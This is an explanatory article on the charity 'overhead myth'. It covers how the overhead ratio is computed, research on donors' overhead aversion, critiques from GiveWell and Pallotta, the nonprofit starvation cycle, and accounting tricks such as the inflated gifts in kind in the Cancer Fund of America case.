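# The charity "overhead myth": how a misleading proxy came to stand for impact

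## What the overhead ratio measures and why donors use it

A charity's overhead is the money it spends on administration and fundraising rather than on its programs, such as running a shelter or vaccinating children. The overhead myth is the belief that a charity does more good when overhead makes up a smaller share of its spending. For decades, American donors and the organizations that rate charities for them treated low overhead as the mark of a good charity. Critics objected that the ratio shows only how a charity divides its spending, not its impact, which is the difference it makes to the people or causes it serves compared with what would have happened without it. In 2013, three large US charity information organizations came to agree with the critics and said so in an open letter to donors titled "The Overhead Myth".

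### From a tax return to a percentage

The overhead ratio is overhead divided by total spending. Some raters instead publish the program expense ratio, which is program spending divided by total spending, so the two ratios add up to one. *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, an article by the economist Jonathan Meer for IZA World of Labor, counts support staff salaries, information technology, legal services and insurance as administration. Fundraising is the cost of soliciting contributions, including grants from foundations and government.

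In the United States, the figures come from Form 990, the public annual tax return of charities. The full form includes a grid with a row for each type of cost, such as salaries, rent or travel, and columns for programs, management (administration) and fundraising. The charity divides each cost among the columns. The cost of textbooks is easy to assign, but the pay of someone who does several jobs is not. The tax authority's instructions put a chief executive's salary under management, except the share for time spent directly supervising programs or fundraising. The charity assigns that share to those columns using a reasonable method, usually based on recorded or estimated hours.

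A hypothetical charity teaches adults to read and spends $1,000,000 a year. Its director earns $100,000 and spends 50 percent of the work week supervising tutors, 30 percent on budgets and the board, and 20 percent asking for donations.

| Cost | Programs | Administration | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, books, classrooms | $730,000 | – | – |
| Office, accounting, insurance | – | $110,000 | – |
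| Appeal letters and events | – | – | $60,000 |
| Director's salary | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $780,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 |

Overhead comes to $220,000, so the overhead ratio is 22 percent and the program expense ratio is 78 percent. If the director instead estimates that the same week was 70 percent supervision, 20 percent management and 10 percent fundraising, overhead drops to $200,000 and the ratio to 20 percent, although the charity has spent the same money on the same things. The grid also doesn't record how many adults learned to read.

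### Why raters chose it

The overhead ratio is practical for rating bodies. Charity Navigator, one of the largest American evaluators, draws on tax data that already exist for thousands of charities. A single division for each charity gives a percentage that a rater can use to compare an animal shelter with a cancer fund. Impact is harder to compare because charities do not report it on tax returns, estimating it can take a field study, and the results come in units that do not convert into one another. Meer points out that it is far easier to judge whether a food pantry feeds hungry people than whether a charity funding long-term disease research spends its money wisely.

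Use of the ratio spread well beyond charity raters. *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?* (Charles, Sloan and Schubert, 2020) describes joint fundraising campaigns whose lists give donors only each charity's name and overhead ratio. Some governments wrote overhead limits into law. South Korea caps administration and fundraising costs at 10 percent of the funds a charity raises, and Austria makes donations tax deductible only if the charity keeps certain administrative costs at or below 10 percent of donations.

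A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Goodhart's law warns that such a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people are rewarded for it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, formulated the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had noticed a steady statistical relationship between the money supply and interest rates, but it broke down when they tried to use it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The law applies to charities only if somebody rewards them for a low overhead ratio. Raters can do so with stars and grades, but the money comes from donors, so much depends on whether donors respond.

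### What donors do with the number

Donors say they care about overhead. In a survey by Hope Consulting, donors who researched charities before giving most often looked for information on administrative efficiency. In another survey, over a third of Americans believed that a typical charity spends more than half of its donations on administration, and that charities should spend much less on it.

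It is harder to tell from donors' behavior how they respond to overhead. Researchers who compared charities' accounts with their income have variously found that higher overhead goes with lower donations, with higher donations, or with neither. These mixed results are not so surprising, since a well-run charity may both employ more administrators and attract more gifts. Following the same charities over time gives better evidence. In workplace giving campaigns, according to IZA World of Labor, employees became less likely to give to a charity after its overhead ratio rose, and those who still gave donated less.

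Meer's own study leaves less doubt. It examined a crowdfunding site where schoolteachers requested money for classroom projects and the site added certain costs to each request. Those costs had no connection with the quality of the project, so a donor could not reasonably take them as information about the teacher. Donors were still less likely to fund a project when the added costs were high relative to the amount the teacher needed. Researchers use the term "overhead aversion" for this reluctance to give when some of the money pays for overhead.

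In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) tested whether the aversion to overhead means that people value low overhead more than a larger effect. They ran four online studies with imaginary charities. In the first, Charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. Charity A was much more cost-effective, meaning it had more impact per dollar with all costs counted: $200 per life against $500. The 94 participants stated how much they would give, up to $500. Those who saw only one charity offered an average of $156 to A or $254 to B. Those who saw both favored A, offering an average of $310 to A and $102 to B.

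Caviola and colleagues attribute the reversal to "evaluability bias", the tendency to weight features by how easy they are to judge rather than by how much they matter on reflection. Someone who reads that a charity saves two lives per $1,000 has no idea whether that is a lot. An overhead ratio of 5 percent is easier to judge because percentages run from 0 to 100. The psychologist Christopher Hsee had earlier found the same pattern with second-hand music dictionaries. People shown only one of two dictionaries offered more for the clean copy with 10,000 entries than for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but people shown both preferred the larger one.

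In the second study, which had 201 participants, three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had overhead of 5, 30 and 90 percent. People who saw only one of them offered, on average, $284, $192 and $117 respectively. A fourth charity, with 5 percent overhead, saved only two lives per $1,000 but attracted $316, statistically indistinguishable from the $284. Participants without a comparison therefore gave no visible weight to the three extra lives. When the researchers paired the fourth charity with each of the others, the more effective charity received more every time, but its lead shrank as its overhead rose. At 90 percent overhead the split was $241 to $161, a gap that could be due to chance. So people still put some value on low overhead when they could see how many lives each charity saved.

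A third study measured impact in tons of carbon dioxide instead of lives. People who saw only one charity favored low overhead again, while people who saw both showed no clear preference. In the fourth study, Caviola and colleagues tested describing the lives saved as a share of the lives at risk. People offered an average of $287 to a charity that saved "2 lives", but $224 when the description was two lives out of every ten at risk.

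All these gifts were hypothetical, the groups were small (about 30 people each in the first study), and participants received a figure for lives saved that real donors seldom have. However, FORRT's *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication of the central result by Spiteri in 2022, using animal charities.

### The experiment with 40,000 letters

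The best-known evidence from real donations is an experiment that Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy published in *Science* in 2014. Uri Gneezy describes the design in *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, published in Behavioral Scientist. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking them to support a new program that cost $20,000. The researchers randomly divided the recipients into four groups of 10,000, one of which received a plain request. The other three were told that a private donor had already given $10,000. One of these groups was told that the money was a first contribution to the program, another that it would match new gifts dollar for dollar, and the third that it would pay all the overhead, so every further dollar would go to the program.

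| Letter | Share who gave | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.36% | $8,040 |
| First contribution of $10,000 | 4.75% | $13,220 |
| Matching grant up to $10,000 | 4.41% | $12,210 |
| Overhead already paid | 8.55% | $23,120 |

The headline of KPBS's *San Diego Study Shows How To Double Charitable Giving* comes from the last two rows. Nearly all of the overhead-free group's advantage came from the number of givers, because the promise brought in people who would otherwise have given nothing. The average gift works out to about $27 in that group and about $28 in the two other groups that heard about the private donor.

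The promise was also, in a sense, about bookkeeping, because the foundation had the same $10,000 in all three cases. Money is interchangeable, so a dollar that pays the rent frees another dollar for the classroom.

Later tests support the finding that donors are averse to overhead. FORRT's *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* lists a 2018 study by Camerer and colleagues as a successful replication of the 2014 work. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, reran a set of older studies with 1,403 American participants, under a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. Participants divided an imaginary budget between two charities that each prevented five deaths per $1,000, though one spent $200 of that on advertising and the other $100. They gave about three quarters of the budget to the charity that spent less on advertising, although an even split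 would have done as much good.

The finding that donors give more when overhead is lower has been replicated, according to the newest assessment, a July 2026 working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) summarizes the paper. Only about 60 percent of replications in research on giving reached the same conclusion as the original study. Several ideas popular with fundraisers failed to replicate, including the idea that pictures of watching eyes make people generous.

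### Waste, or the wish to reach the cause

Evaluability bias helps explain why overhead can outweigh lives saved in donors' decisions, but it does not explain why people dislike overhead in the first place. There are two main explanations for that dislike. Donors may see high overhead as a sign of waste from incompetence or corruption. Or they may want their own gift to reach the cause, regardless of what the charity achieves as a whole. Gneezy illustrates this second motive with a donor who boards a plane, finds the charity's chief executive in first class, and minds having paid for the seat.

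The 40,000 letters cannot establish why donors dislike overhead, as Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva (2023) point out in *What drives overhead aversion in charity?*. Donors might, for instance, take a wealthy donor's agreement to pay a charity's office costs as a sign of confidence in its managers. The 2014 paper also contained a laboratory test that comes closer to an answer. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *studies detail how operating costs and grim statistics affect donor behavior*, 449 undergraduates each chose which of two charities would get $100. They picked a charity less often when its overhead was high, but this aversion disappeared when they were told that an anonymous donor had covered the overhead. If the students had been worried about waste, a wasteful charity should have put them off no matter who paid its overhead.

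The result only partly held when Charles and colleagues repeated the test online with participants who were not students. Covering the overhead removed the aversion to a charity with a ratio of 67 percent but not to one with a ratio of 33 percent. No obvious motive would produce that pattern.

In an Irish experiment, Samahita and Lades (2021) tested whether donors respond differently when a charity cannot avoid its overhead costs. *The Unintended Side Effects of Regulating Charities* reports that 1,032 people divided €10 between themselves and a series of unnamed charities. When higher salaries and fundraising costs cut the program share from 80 to 60 percent, gifts fell by 18.1 percent. When legally required paperwork caused the same cut, gifts fell by 15.1 percent. Donors penalized the required costs almost as heavily, which suggests that they mostly object to less of their gift reaching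 the cause, rather than to waste.

Chan and Feldman's participants likewise preferred a charity whose overhead another donor had paid, giving it about two thirds of their money. But in that scenario, a $100 gift put $100 into helping children at that charity and only $50 at the other. Someone who cared only about what an extra dollar would do could make the same choice, so the result is weak evidence that donors have a special attachment to their own gifts.

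The strongest evidence for the waste account comes from Bavaria, where Cagala and colleagues worked with two districts of the Protestant Church on their yearly appeal for building repairs and similar projects. One group of church members read that the wider state church was refunding 30 percent of the cost of the mailing. A second group read that the district had cut that cost by 30 percent. Both letters described the same saving, but only the second suggested good management. Among strongly committed donors, those the researchers expected to give at least the amount the church suggested, the second letter raised average gifts by 21.1 percent. A third letter, in which the state church paid the whole cost, had no significant effect on these donors, although it closely resembled Gneezy's overhead-free offer. It made less committed members less likely to give, perhaps because they felt their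 own money was less needed.

Cagala and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation rests on an assumption about how people read one sentence in a letter. German churches also face recurring complaints about wasteful spending. *How High Is Too High?*, a survey experiment, also supports a role for distrust. As overhead rose, donors trusted charities less and gave less as a result. Gifts to human service charities dropped substantially at 35 percent overhead, while gifts to health care charities held steady until 50 percent.

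On balance, the experiments suggest that people making a single gift to an unfamiliar charity dislike overhead mainly because they want their money to reach the cause, while committed supporters judging an institution they have dealt with for years mainly fear waste. Evidence of good management may reassure a supporter who fears waste, but it does nothing for a donor who wants someone else to pay for the office. The nonprofit charity: water meets that donor's wish by having a separate group of private donors pay all of its overhead, so that every other gift goes entirely to the cause.

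## Why low overhead does not show that a charity does more good

Donors who want their money to reach the cause presumably also want it to do some good there. The overhead ratio bears only on the first of these wishes, as a short formula makes clear:

*good done per dollar = (1 − overhead ratio) × good done per program dollar*

A charity's cost-effectiveness is, by definition, its program expense ratio multiplied by what its programs achieve with each dollar they receive. How much each factor matters when comparing charities depends on how much it differs from one charity to the next.

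The first factor, the share of spending that goes to programs, differs little between most charities. Dean Karlan (2014), an economist at Yale, analyzed the tax returns of almost 55,000 American charities with revenue above $1 million and found that only 2.5 percent had an overhead ratio above 50 percent. For nearly all of them, this share is between 0.5 and 1, so moving a gift from one to another can at most double it. A more ordinary move, from a charity with 30 percent overhead to one with 10 percent, raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of 29 percent. There are extreme exceptions, such as a charity mentioned in the blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Identifying the Worst Charities* (2013), which spent $110 million on fundraising over ten years and had revenue of $128 million. Even critics of the ratio grant that it helps to expose such cases.

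According to Giving What We Can's *Aren’t the best charities those with the lowest overhead costs?* (2023), one charity can be tens or even hundreds of times better than another, partly because some programs work much better than others. When two charities get the same results from each program dollar, the one with lower overhead is still better, but a donor who knows only their overhead ratios cannot tell whether their results are the same.

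In *Charities and Administration Costs* (2015), Caroline Fiennes, a former charity chief executive who founded the British consultancy Giving Evidence, gives an example of how badly the overhead ratio can mislead. Two programs each give 1,000 children a drug against diarrhoea. Each spends £1,000 on finding the children, housing the team and managing the money, but one drug costs £1 per child and the other £10. The cheaper program therefore has the higher overhead, 50% against about 9%, although both treat the same number of children.

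| | £1 drug | £10 drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Administration | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Total | £2,000 | £11,000 |
| Overhead ratio | 50% | 9% |
| Cost per child | £2 | £11 |

If the drugs work equally well, the program with 50 percent overhead is more than five times as cost-effective. Under the formula, it treats 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 children per pound, against 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other. The more cost-effective program has the higher overhead ratio because its drug is cheaper. A charity that negotiated a lower drug price would raise its overhead ratio without wasting anything.

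### GiveWell and the effective altruists

Former hedge fund analysts started GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, to find out which charities could show that their work helped people. GiveWell criticized the overhead ratio from the beginning. *Which of these boasts is not like the others?*, a post from January 2007, imagines a carmaker boasting that only 10 percent of its spending goes on planning and design, and a film studio that saves money with a volunteer director. Real charities make the same kind of boast, yet companies spend heavily on overhead such as executives' pay, technology and tracking results because it pays off. GiveWell's criticism also came from experience with charities that were disorganized and could not explain in detail what they did or whether it worked.

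Matthew Monberg, who worked for the charity Children's HopeChest, objected in the comments that good accounting removes much of the problem. He argued that because a charity splits its chief executive's pay between programs and overhead, a more expensive executive would change the dollar amounts but not the percentages. That is true only if the executive's time is split in the same proportions as the whole budget. If the adult reading charity described earlier hired a new director at double the current $100,000 salary, it would add $50,000 to programs and $50,000 to overhead, and its overhead ratio would rise from 22 to 24.5 percent. The charity would look worse even if the new director doubled the number of adults who learned to read.

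Monberg had a point about how costs are reported. GiveWell's *Pitfalls of the overhead ratio?* (May 2009) acknowledges that charities can and do report many evaluation and planning costs as program expenses. But donors and managers may still think of such work as overhead and skimp on it, even where the tax return would not count it that way. GiveWell's *The worst way to pick a charity* (December 2009) compares choosing a charity by its overhead ratio to choosing a doctor by the percentage of revenue spent on medicine.

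Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, have made two arguments against using overhead to judge how much good a charity does. EA Forum's *Relationship between overheads and effectiveness* sets out both. The first is that the overhead ratio leaves out results. William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, imagines a charity that gives doughnuts to hungry police officers and spends 0.1 percent on overhead. Nearly all of its money goes to its program, but the program does almost no good. A program can also do harm. In Giving Evidence's *We tried to update our analysis of charities’ performance* (2019), Fiennes cites a real program that was supposed to reduce teenage pregnancies and increased them. She observes that spending more on administration would have been better in that case, because less money would have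 gone into doing harm.

Overhead can also raise the second factor, the good done per program dollar. In *Charities and Waste* (2011), Kaufman says a charity should raise administration from 15 to 30 percent of its budget if that doubles the effect of its remaining program money. By the formula, good done per dollar would rise 65 percent, from 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 to 0.70 × 2 = 1.40. Doubling is a generous assumption, but the charity would do more good per dollar with any improvement in its programs above about 21 percent.

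The evidence that spending on overhead helps charities do more good consists mostly of individual cases. Fiennes describes Chance UK, which provides mentors for primary school children at risk of antisocial behavior. It paid for an evaluation, which found that male mentors were best for children with behavioral difficulties, while children with emotional problems responded better to women. The Disability Law Service, which gives disabled people legal advice, hired more secretaries to take routine work off its solicitors. Administration became a larger share of its costs, but it served more people for less money overall. These cases show that overhead can be worth paying for, but a donor can't conclude from them that a particular charity with high overhead is spending it well.

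### Pallotta's case for growth

Dan Pallotta, an American fundraiser, argued that the demand for low overhead limits how much money charities have, keeping them too small for the problems they face. He made this argument in his book *Uncharitable* (2008) and in a TED talk, *The way we think about charity is dead wrong* (2013), which has drawn more than five million views.

Pallotta says charities are held to different rules from everyone else in five areas, starting with pay. He put the median pay of a Stanford business graduate at age 38 at $400,000, and the average for the head of a hunger charity at $84,000. The graduate could stay in business, donate $100,000 a year and still be far better off than if they ran the charity. Donors also dislike paying for advertising, though companies advertise for as long as it brings in money. A film studio can lose $200 million on a flop, while a charity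 whose $1 million fundraising event disappoints has to defend its character. Amazon went six years without returning a profit to investors, but donors expect their gifts to help the needy right away. And because charities cannot pay investors a return, they cannot raise capital on a stock market.

His well-known figure for the combined effect is that 144 nonprofits grew past $50 million in annual revenue between 1970 and 2009, compared with 46,136 businesses.

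These rules had affected Pallotta's own company, which organized long-distance bicycle rides for AIDS charities and three-day walks for breast cancer, and bought full-page newspaper advertisements to recruit participants. The walks started with $350,000 and in five years raised $194 million for breast cancer research after expenses. The company's events spent 40 percent of their takings on recruitment, customer service and similar costs. In 2002, after criticism in the press, the sponsor left and the company closed. The sponsor then ran its own events, and net income for research fell by 84 percent in a year.

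The comparison with $350,000 makes the return look better than it was, because the seed money was a small part of what the events cost. According to a note on the author in Pallotta's essay *Rethink Charity*, the company's events together grossed $556 million and netted $305 million over nine years. They therefore cost $251 million and raised about $2.20 for each dollar spent. That is still a good return, but a donor who looked only at the overhead ratio would have thought it scandalous.

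The average cost of fundraising can differ greatly from its marginal cost. The average cost is everything a charity spends on fundraising divided by everything it raises, while the marginal cost is what it takes to raise one more dollar. Suppose the adult reading charity raises its $1,000,000 annual budget at a fundraising cost of $80,000, an average of 8 cents per dollar. An extra mailing would cost $60,000 and bring in $100,000. Its marginal cost of 60 cents per dollar is far above the average, and it would raise the overhead ratio from 22 to about 25 percent, but the charity would have $40,000 more for teaching. A charity that wants as much money as possible for its programs should keep expanding its fundraising until another dollar spent on it brings in only a dollar. A low average cost may mean that the charity stopped long before that point.

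### How far Pallotta's argument holds

The growth figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The count of 144 nonprofits appears to come from *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Perreault, 2007), a study by the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits. The study counted only organizations founded in or after 1970 that had reached $50 million by 2003, not 2009, and it excluded hospitals and colleges, many of which are large nonprofits. Foster and Perreault presented the number as a sign that growth was more common than people believed.

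Businesses also have paying customers, an advantage unrelated to donors' attitudes. A company earns more revenue when it sells more hamburgers, but taking in more homeless people raises a shelter's costs without bringing in revenue to cover them. Most of the large nonprofits in the study had found someone else to pay regularly. Government was the main funder for 40 percent of them, and service fees were the main source for another 33 percent. Individual donors were the main source for only 6 percent. Pallotta could reply that so few grew on individual gifts because donors won't tolerate the marketing, and the numbers fit that explanation too. They cannot show how much of the gap would close if donors stopped caring about overhead.

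A second difficulty is that one charity's fundraising may reduce another's income. If half of the $100,000 from the reading charity's mailing would otherwise have gone to other causes, those causes lose $50,000 while the reading charity gains $40,000. The mailing then does good overall only if the reading charity achieves over 25 percent more per dollar than the charities that lost out. Pallotta accepts that his argument depends on fundraising increasing total giving. He also says that American giving has stayed at about 2 percent of GDP since the 1970s, and blames the limits on marketing. But we would also expect a constant share if charities' appeals mainly moved gifts among them. His own events may well have brought in new money, since they offered people an experience as well as a request, but that is a guess.

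In its review of Dan Pallotta's *Uncharitable* (2008), GiveWell highly recommended the book and singled out the chapter attacking donors who ask how much of their dollar goes straight to programs. GiveWell also had no objection to high pay, as long as people looked at how much good somebody did and what it cost. But GiveWell and Pallotta disagree about what donors should look for instead. Pallotta tells donors to ask about the scale of a charity's dreams, the resources it needs, and how it measures progress. GiveWell looks first for evidence that a program works, and only then asks whether the charity could use more money.

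The order matters because growth multiplies a program's results, and a program that achieves nothing will still achieve nothing when it is larger. The $194 million is the amount raised for breast cancer research, and Pallotta gives no figure for what the research accomplished. He does recognize the problem in *Rethink Charity*, where he points out that a soup kitchen can put 90 percent of donations into the cause and still serve rancid soup. A large advertising budget would help that kitchen grow without improving the soup.

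### Do better charities spend more on administration?

Some critics went further and claimed that good charities have higher overhead. Karlan tested this in 2011 by comparing the administration costs of charities that GiveWell rated highly with those of charities it did not rate highly. He later wrote, in *An Economist's Guide to Year-End Charitable Giving* (2012), that the more effective organizations tended to have slightly higher expense ratios.

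Fiennes repeated the exercise in Giving Evidence's *Good charities spend more on administration than less good charities spend* (2013). Of the charities GiveWell reviewed in 2011, those it recommended spent an average of 11.5 percent on administration, and the rest spent 10.8 percent. She used the finding to oppose proposals in Britain to cap charities' administration costs, arguing that a cap would steer donors toward weaker charities.

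nfpSynergy, a British research consultancy that works with charities, went through the data over a Christmas break. It agreed that administration costs are a poor way to judge a charity, but found that the numbers did not support the headline. The recommended group consisted of six charities, whose administration costs ranged from 2 to 22 percent. The p-value was 0.89, which means that if there were no real difference between such groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 89 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent. Karlan's analysis had not found a significant difference in administration costs either (p = 0.35), though it did find one in fundraising costs.

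Fiennes had also pointed to GiveWell's 2009 ratings, in which average administration costs rose with each grade, from 9.5 percent for charities without a recommendation to 16 percent for those rated gold. But only two charities were rated gold and four silver. Without those six, the gap in average costs between recommended charities and the rest shrinks to about a quarter of a percentage point.

In a reply under nfpSynergy's article, Fiennes said that she had published all her data and never hidden her sample size. She said that arguments about overhead usually have no data points, whereas hers had six, and that anybody who wanted a bigger sample should find one. She had made a better argument earlier, in the comments on her own post, that even a finding of no relationship would be progress because many people assume that higher administration costs mean worse performance.

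The sample was too small to show either that administration spending and charity quality are positively related or that they are unrelated. One commenter put the margin of error on the 2009 average for recommended charities at about two percentage points either way, so good charities might just as easily spend slightly less. Fiennes still repeated the claim that they spend more in her 2015 report. When Giving Evidence tried to update the analysis in 2019, it found usable figures for only six recommended charities and five others, and gave up. Fiennes then wrote that administration spending was probably unrelated to whether a charity's program works.

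Using GiveWell's ratings as the measure of a good charity created another problem. The blog Common Capital objected that GiveWell rewards charities for gathering evidence, sharing information and keeping direct costs low, all of which tend to increase the share of spending that goes to administration. On this view, the choice of measure partly guaranteed the result. The objection is strongest for evidence and information, since a charity could do excellent work without documenting it. It is weaker for low direct costs, because delivering the same help for less money is better. Low direct costs raise this share for the same reason that the £1 drug does.

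Habitat for Humanity provided better data because its affiliates all produce the same thing, houses for low-income buyers. Jason Coupet and Jessica Berrett of North Carolina State University studied 666 of its American affiliates. According to NC State's *Study: Widely Used Nonprofit Efficiency Tool Doesn’t Work* (2018), they collected each affiliate's spending on overhead, programs and fundraising, and the number of houses it provided, then scored the affiliates by two standard methods. Data envelopment analysis compares each organization with those that get the most output from similar inputs. Stochastic frontier analysis also estimates the most an organization could produce, but allows that some of the shortfall may be due to luck or errors in the data.

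The two methods largely agreed on which affiliates were efficient, but affiliates with lower overhead tended to rank lower on efficiency. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Why low overhead is such a bad proxy for efficiency* (2018) quotes two cases from the researchers. An affiliate with 1 percent overhead produced two houses, while one with 32 percent produced 382 and was the most efficient of all by one of the methods.

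Measuring impact would require knowing how the buyers would have lived otherwise, which a count of houses does not show. Still, the overhead ratio failed even in this favorable setting, where donors did not have to compare houses with vaccines or reading lessons. The result does not establish that overhead made the affiliates efficient, since large affiliates may employ more managers and also build more cheaply because they build more.

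## What charities do when they are judged on overhead

Charities can lower their overhead ratios by spending less on overhead or by reporting less of what they spend on it. They do both, and readers of their tax returns can rarely tell which.

### Cutting real spending

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes how the two responses reinforce each other. Funders start with unrealistic expectations of what it costs to run a charity. Charities feel pressure to meet those expectations, so they spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. Funders take the reported figures as normal and expect the next charity to manage on the same amount or less.

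Gregory and Howard, who worked for the Bridgespan Group, drew much of their evidence from four national youth charities. The charities reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent, but their actual overhead was 17 to 35 percent. A rival that tried to match the reported figures would have had to spend a smaller share on overhead than the four actually did.

Grant rules add to the pressure. The four charities' government contracts all limited spending on indirect costs, a category close to overhead, to 15 percent of the money or less. Another Bridgespan client calculated that administering one government grant used up about 31 percent of its value, although the funder allowed 13 percent. Bridgespan's later study of 20 nonprofits, *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016), found that the median organization had 40 cents of indirect costs for every dollar of direct costs, while most foundations paid 15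 cents.

*Getting What We Pay For* (Hager, Pollak and colleagues, 2004) examined how such shortages affected nine nonprofits. At one, rain came through the roof during the interview and the chief executive swept it out with a push broom. A literacy agency had furniture so battered that a moving company refused to carry it. Its student database was so poor that it could not give funders basic information about outcomes. Funders who wanted to judge the agency by its results rather than its overhead ratio would therefore have had little evidence to use.

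The three nonprofits with the weakest offices each spent under $1.2 million a year and got about half their income from government grants that paid for little overhead. The three strongest were larger and received little or no restricted money. With so few cases, the effect of the grant rules is hard to separate from the effect of being small. One $40 million organization that relied on restricted grants also struggled, which suggests the rules were the problem, but it is a single case. The researchers relied on interviews and site visits and did not measure how much good each organization did.

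Bridgespan (2008) describes a youth network that instead raised overhead from 5 to 20 percent of its budget and doubled the number of communities in which it worked. That is encouraging, but Bridgespan advises nonprofits on this kind of investment and had reason to choose a successful example.

### A test on 23 years of tax returns

If the starvation cycle is widespread, overhead ratios should fall over time. In *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2014), Lecy and Searing tested this on 288,160 Form 990 filings from 1985 to 2007, a sample weighted toward large organizations. After allowing for size and field of work, they found that the average reported overhead ratio fell from 20.9 to 18.3 percent. Administration fell from 19.1 to 15.3 percent of spending, while fundraising rose from 1.8 to 3 percent.

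The drop could have come from a change in which charities were in the sample, so Lecy and Searing also compared all the charities that filed in 1998 with charities of similar size in 2003. Reported overhead fell in this comparison too, among charities with revenue above $100,000.

The decline is well established, but it fits the cycle only loosely. By Lecy and Searing's yearly estimates, about three quarters of it had happened by 1993, before GuideStar, which publishes charities' financial data, started in 1996 and Charity Navigator in 2002. The ratio was lowest in 2003 and then rose by about 0.4 points, although a self-reinforcing cycle should have kept lowering it. The growth in fundraising is also hard to explain if donors punish overhead, though charities may well spend more on appeals when they compete harder for gifts.

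Lecy and Searing had no comparison group of charities free from the pressure, so they cannot show what caused the decline. Computers may have made administration cheaper, for example. Lecy and Searing also cannot separate real cuts from changes in bookkeeping, and they assume the decline combines the two.

A fall in overhead also does not establish that charities achieved less. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle: Does Overhead Spending Really Impact Program Outcomes?*, Altamimi and Liu compared overhead with results at American arts and cultural nonprofits between 2008 and 2018. They found that results improved as overhead rose to a certain level and worsened beyond it. According to their article in The Conversation, attendance was highest at an overhead ratio of about 35 percent. It was 9 percent lower at organizations that spent far too little on overhead and 30 percent lower at those that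 spent far too much.

The formula for good done per dollar allows for such a peak, since each extra dollar of overhead may improve a program less than the one before. But attendance could also be driving overhead, since successful theaters may be able to afford more staff. Marketing also directly affects attendance, so using attendance to measure results favors organizations that spend on marketing. Altamimi and Liu warn that their figure shouldn't be treated as a rule for all nonprofits, because arts organizations have unusually high costs for marketing, travel and security.

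### Moving costs to another column

A charity can report lower overhead without making cuts that might damage it, by putting costs in a different column of its tax return. Hager, Pollak and their colleagues examined returns for 2000 and found that 37 percent of charities that received at least $50,000 in private gifts reported no fundraising costs, as did over 18 percent of those that raised $5 million or more, according to the NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. The same project found that nearly 13 percent of operating charities reported no management costs, according to StratusLive, a software company. In StratusLive's own more recent data, 8.6 percent of charities reported no overhead of any kind.

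A charity can accurately report zero fundraising costs if volunteers or a related organization raised the money. Thomas Pollak, who helped lead the study, said that such reasons explained perhaps half of the reported zeros. If so, almost one in five of all the charities in the group probably reported zero incorrectly.

*The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (2004), a companion report on the nine case studies, explains how these errors come about. Salaries are the largest cost at most nonprofits. At most of the nine, one or two people estimated once a year how everyone had divided their time. Only one organization used time records, and even there the fundraiser charged hours spent writing grant proposals to the programs that the grants would pay for. Another, which had outside professionals prepare its tax return, counted all salaries as program spending, although it employed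 a part-time grant writer and sent out appeals by mail.

A charity can also report its overhead under a separate legal entity. Three of the larger organizations in the study consisted of several corporations but reported nearly all of their overhead under one of them, so the others appeared to have almost none.

Almost every error in the nine case studies made overhead look smaller. Random mistakes should go in both directions, so this suggests that incentives played a part, though a busy bookkeeper may also record every cost as a program expense. One agency planned to change its method because similar agencies reported less overhead. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that charities lacked the resources to track their costs about as often as they tried to hide them.

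In a 2011 study that Lecy and Searing cite, Krishnan and Yetman found better evidence that pressure matters. Charities shifted more costs from overhead to programs as donor pressure grew, and the trend reversed when regulatory oversight increased.

### Counting donated goods as spending

Donated goods can lower the ratio further. A charity that receives a shipment of medicine records the medicine's value as income, and when it passes the medicine on, it records the same value as program spending. No money changes hands, but total spending grows and overhead becomes a smaller share of it.

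The adult reading charity from the earlier example could relabel the $60,000 it spends on appeal letters and events as public education, or hand out donated books that it values at $1,000,000.

| | Programs | Overhead | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | $780,000 | $220,000 | 22% |
| Appeals relabeled | $840,000 | $160,000 | 16% |
| Donated books added | $1,780,000 | $220,000 | 11% |
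| Both | $1,840,000 | $160,000 | 8% |

If the books would fetch only $50,000, an honest valuation would put the ratio in the third row at 21 percent instead of 11.

In May 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), all 50 states and the District of Columbia brought the largest legal case over such accounting, charging Cancer Fund of America and three related charities with deceiving donors. The four had collected more than $187 million. According to the complaint, most of it went to the operators, their families and friends, and professional fundraisers, who often received 85 percent or more of each donation. To hide this, the charities reported more than $223 million in donated goods that they claimed to distribute abroad, although they only passed the goods along.

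The NonProfit Times' *California AG Continues Targeting Gifts In Kind* describes how one company, Charity Services International, arranged such shipments. The company found donated goods, matched them with a client charity and sent them overseas in the client's name for a fee. It was mentioned in the Cancer Fund case but was not a defendant.

The charities also bought goods for as little as 2 to 5 percent of retail price and claimed the full price as spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer charities’ $187 million in donations paid for luxuries and fundraisers* (2015). Cancer Fund of America once reported $2.65 million in expenses for items that had cost it $314,000.

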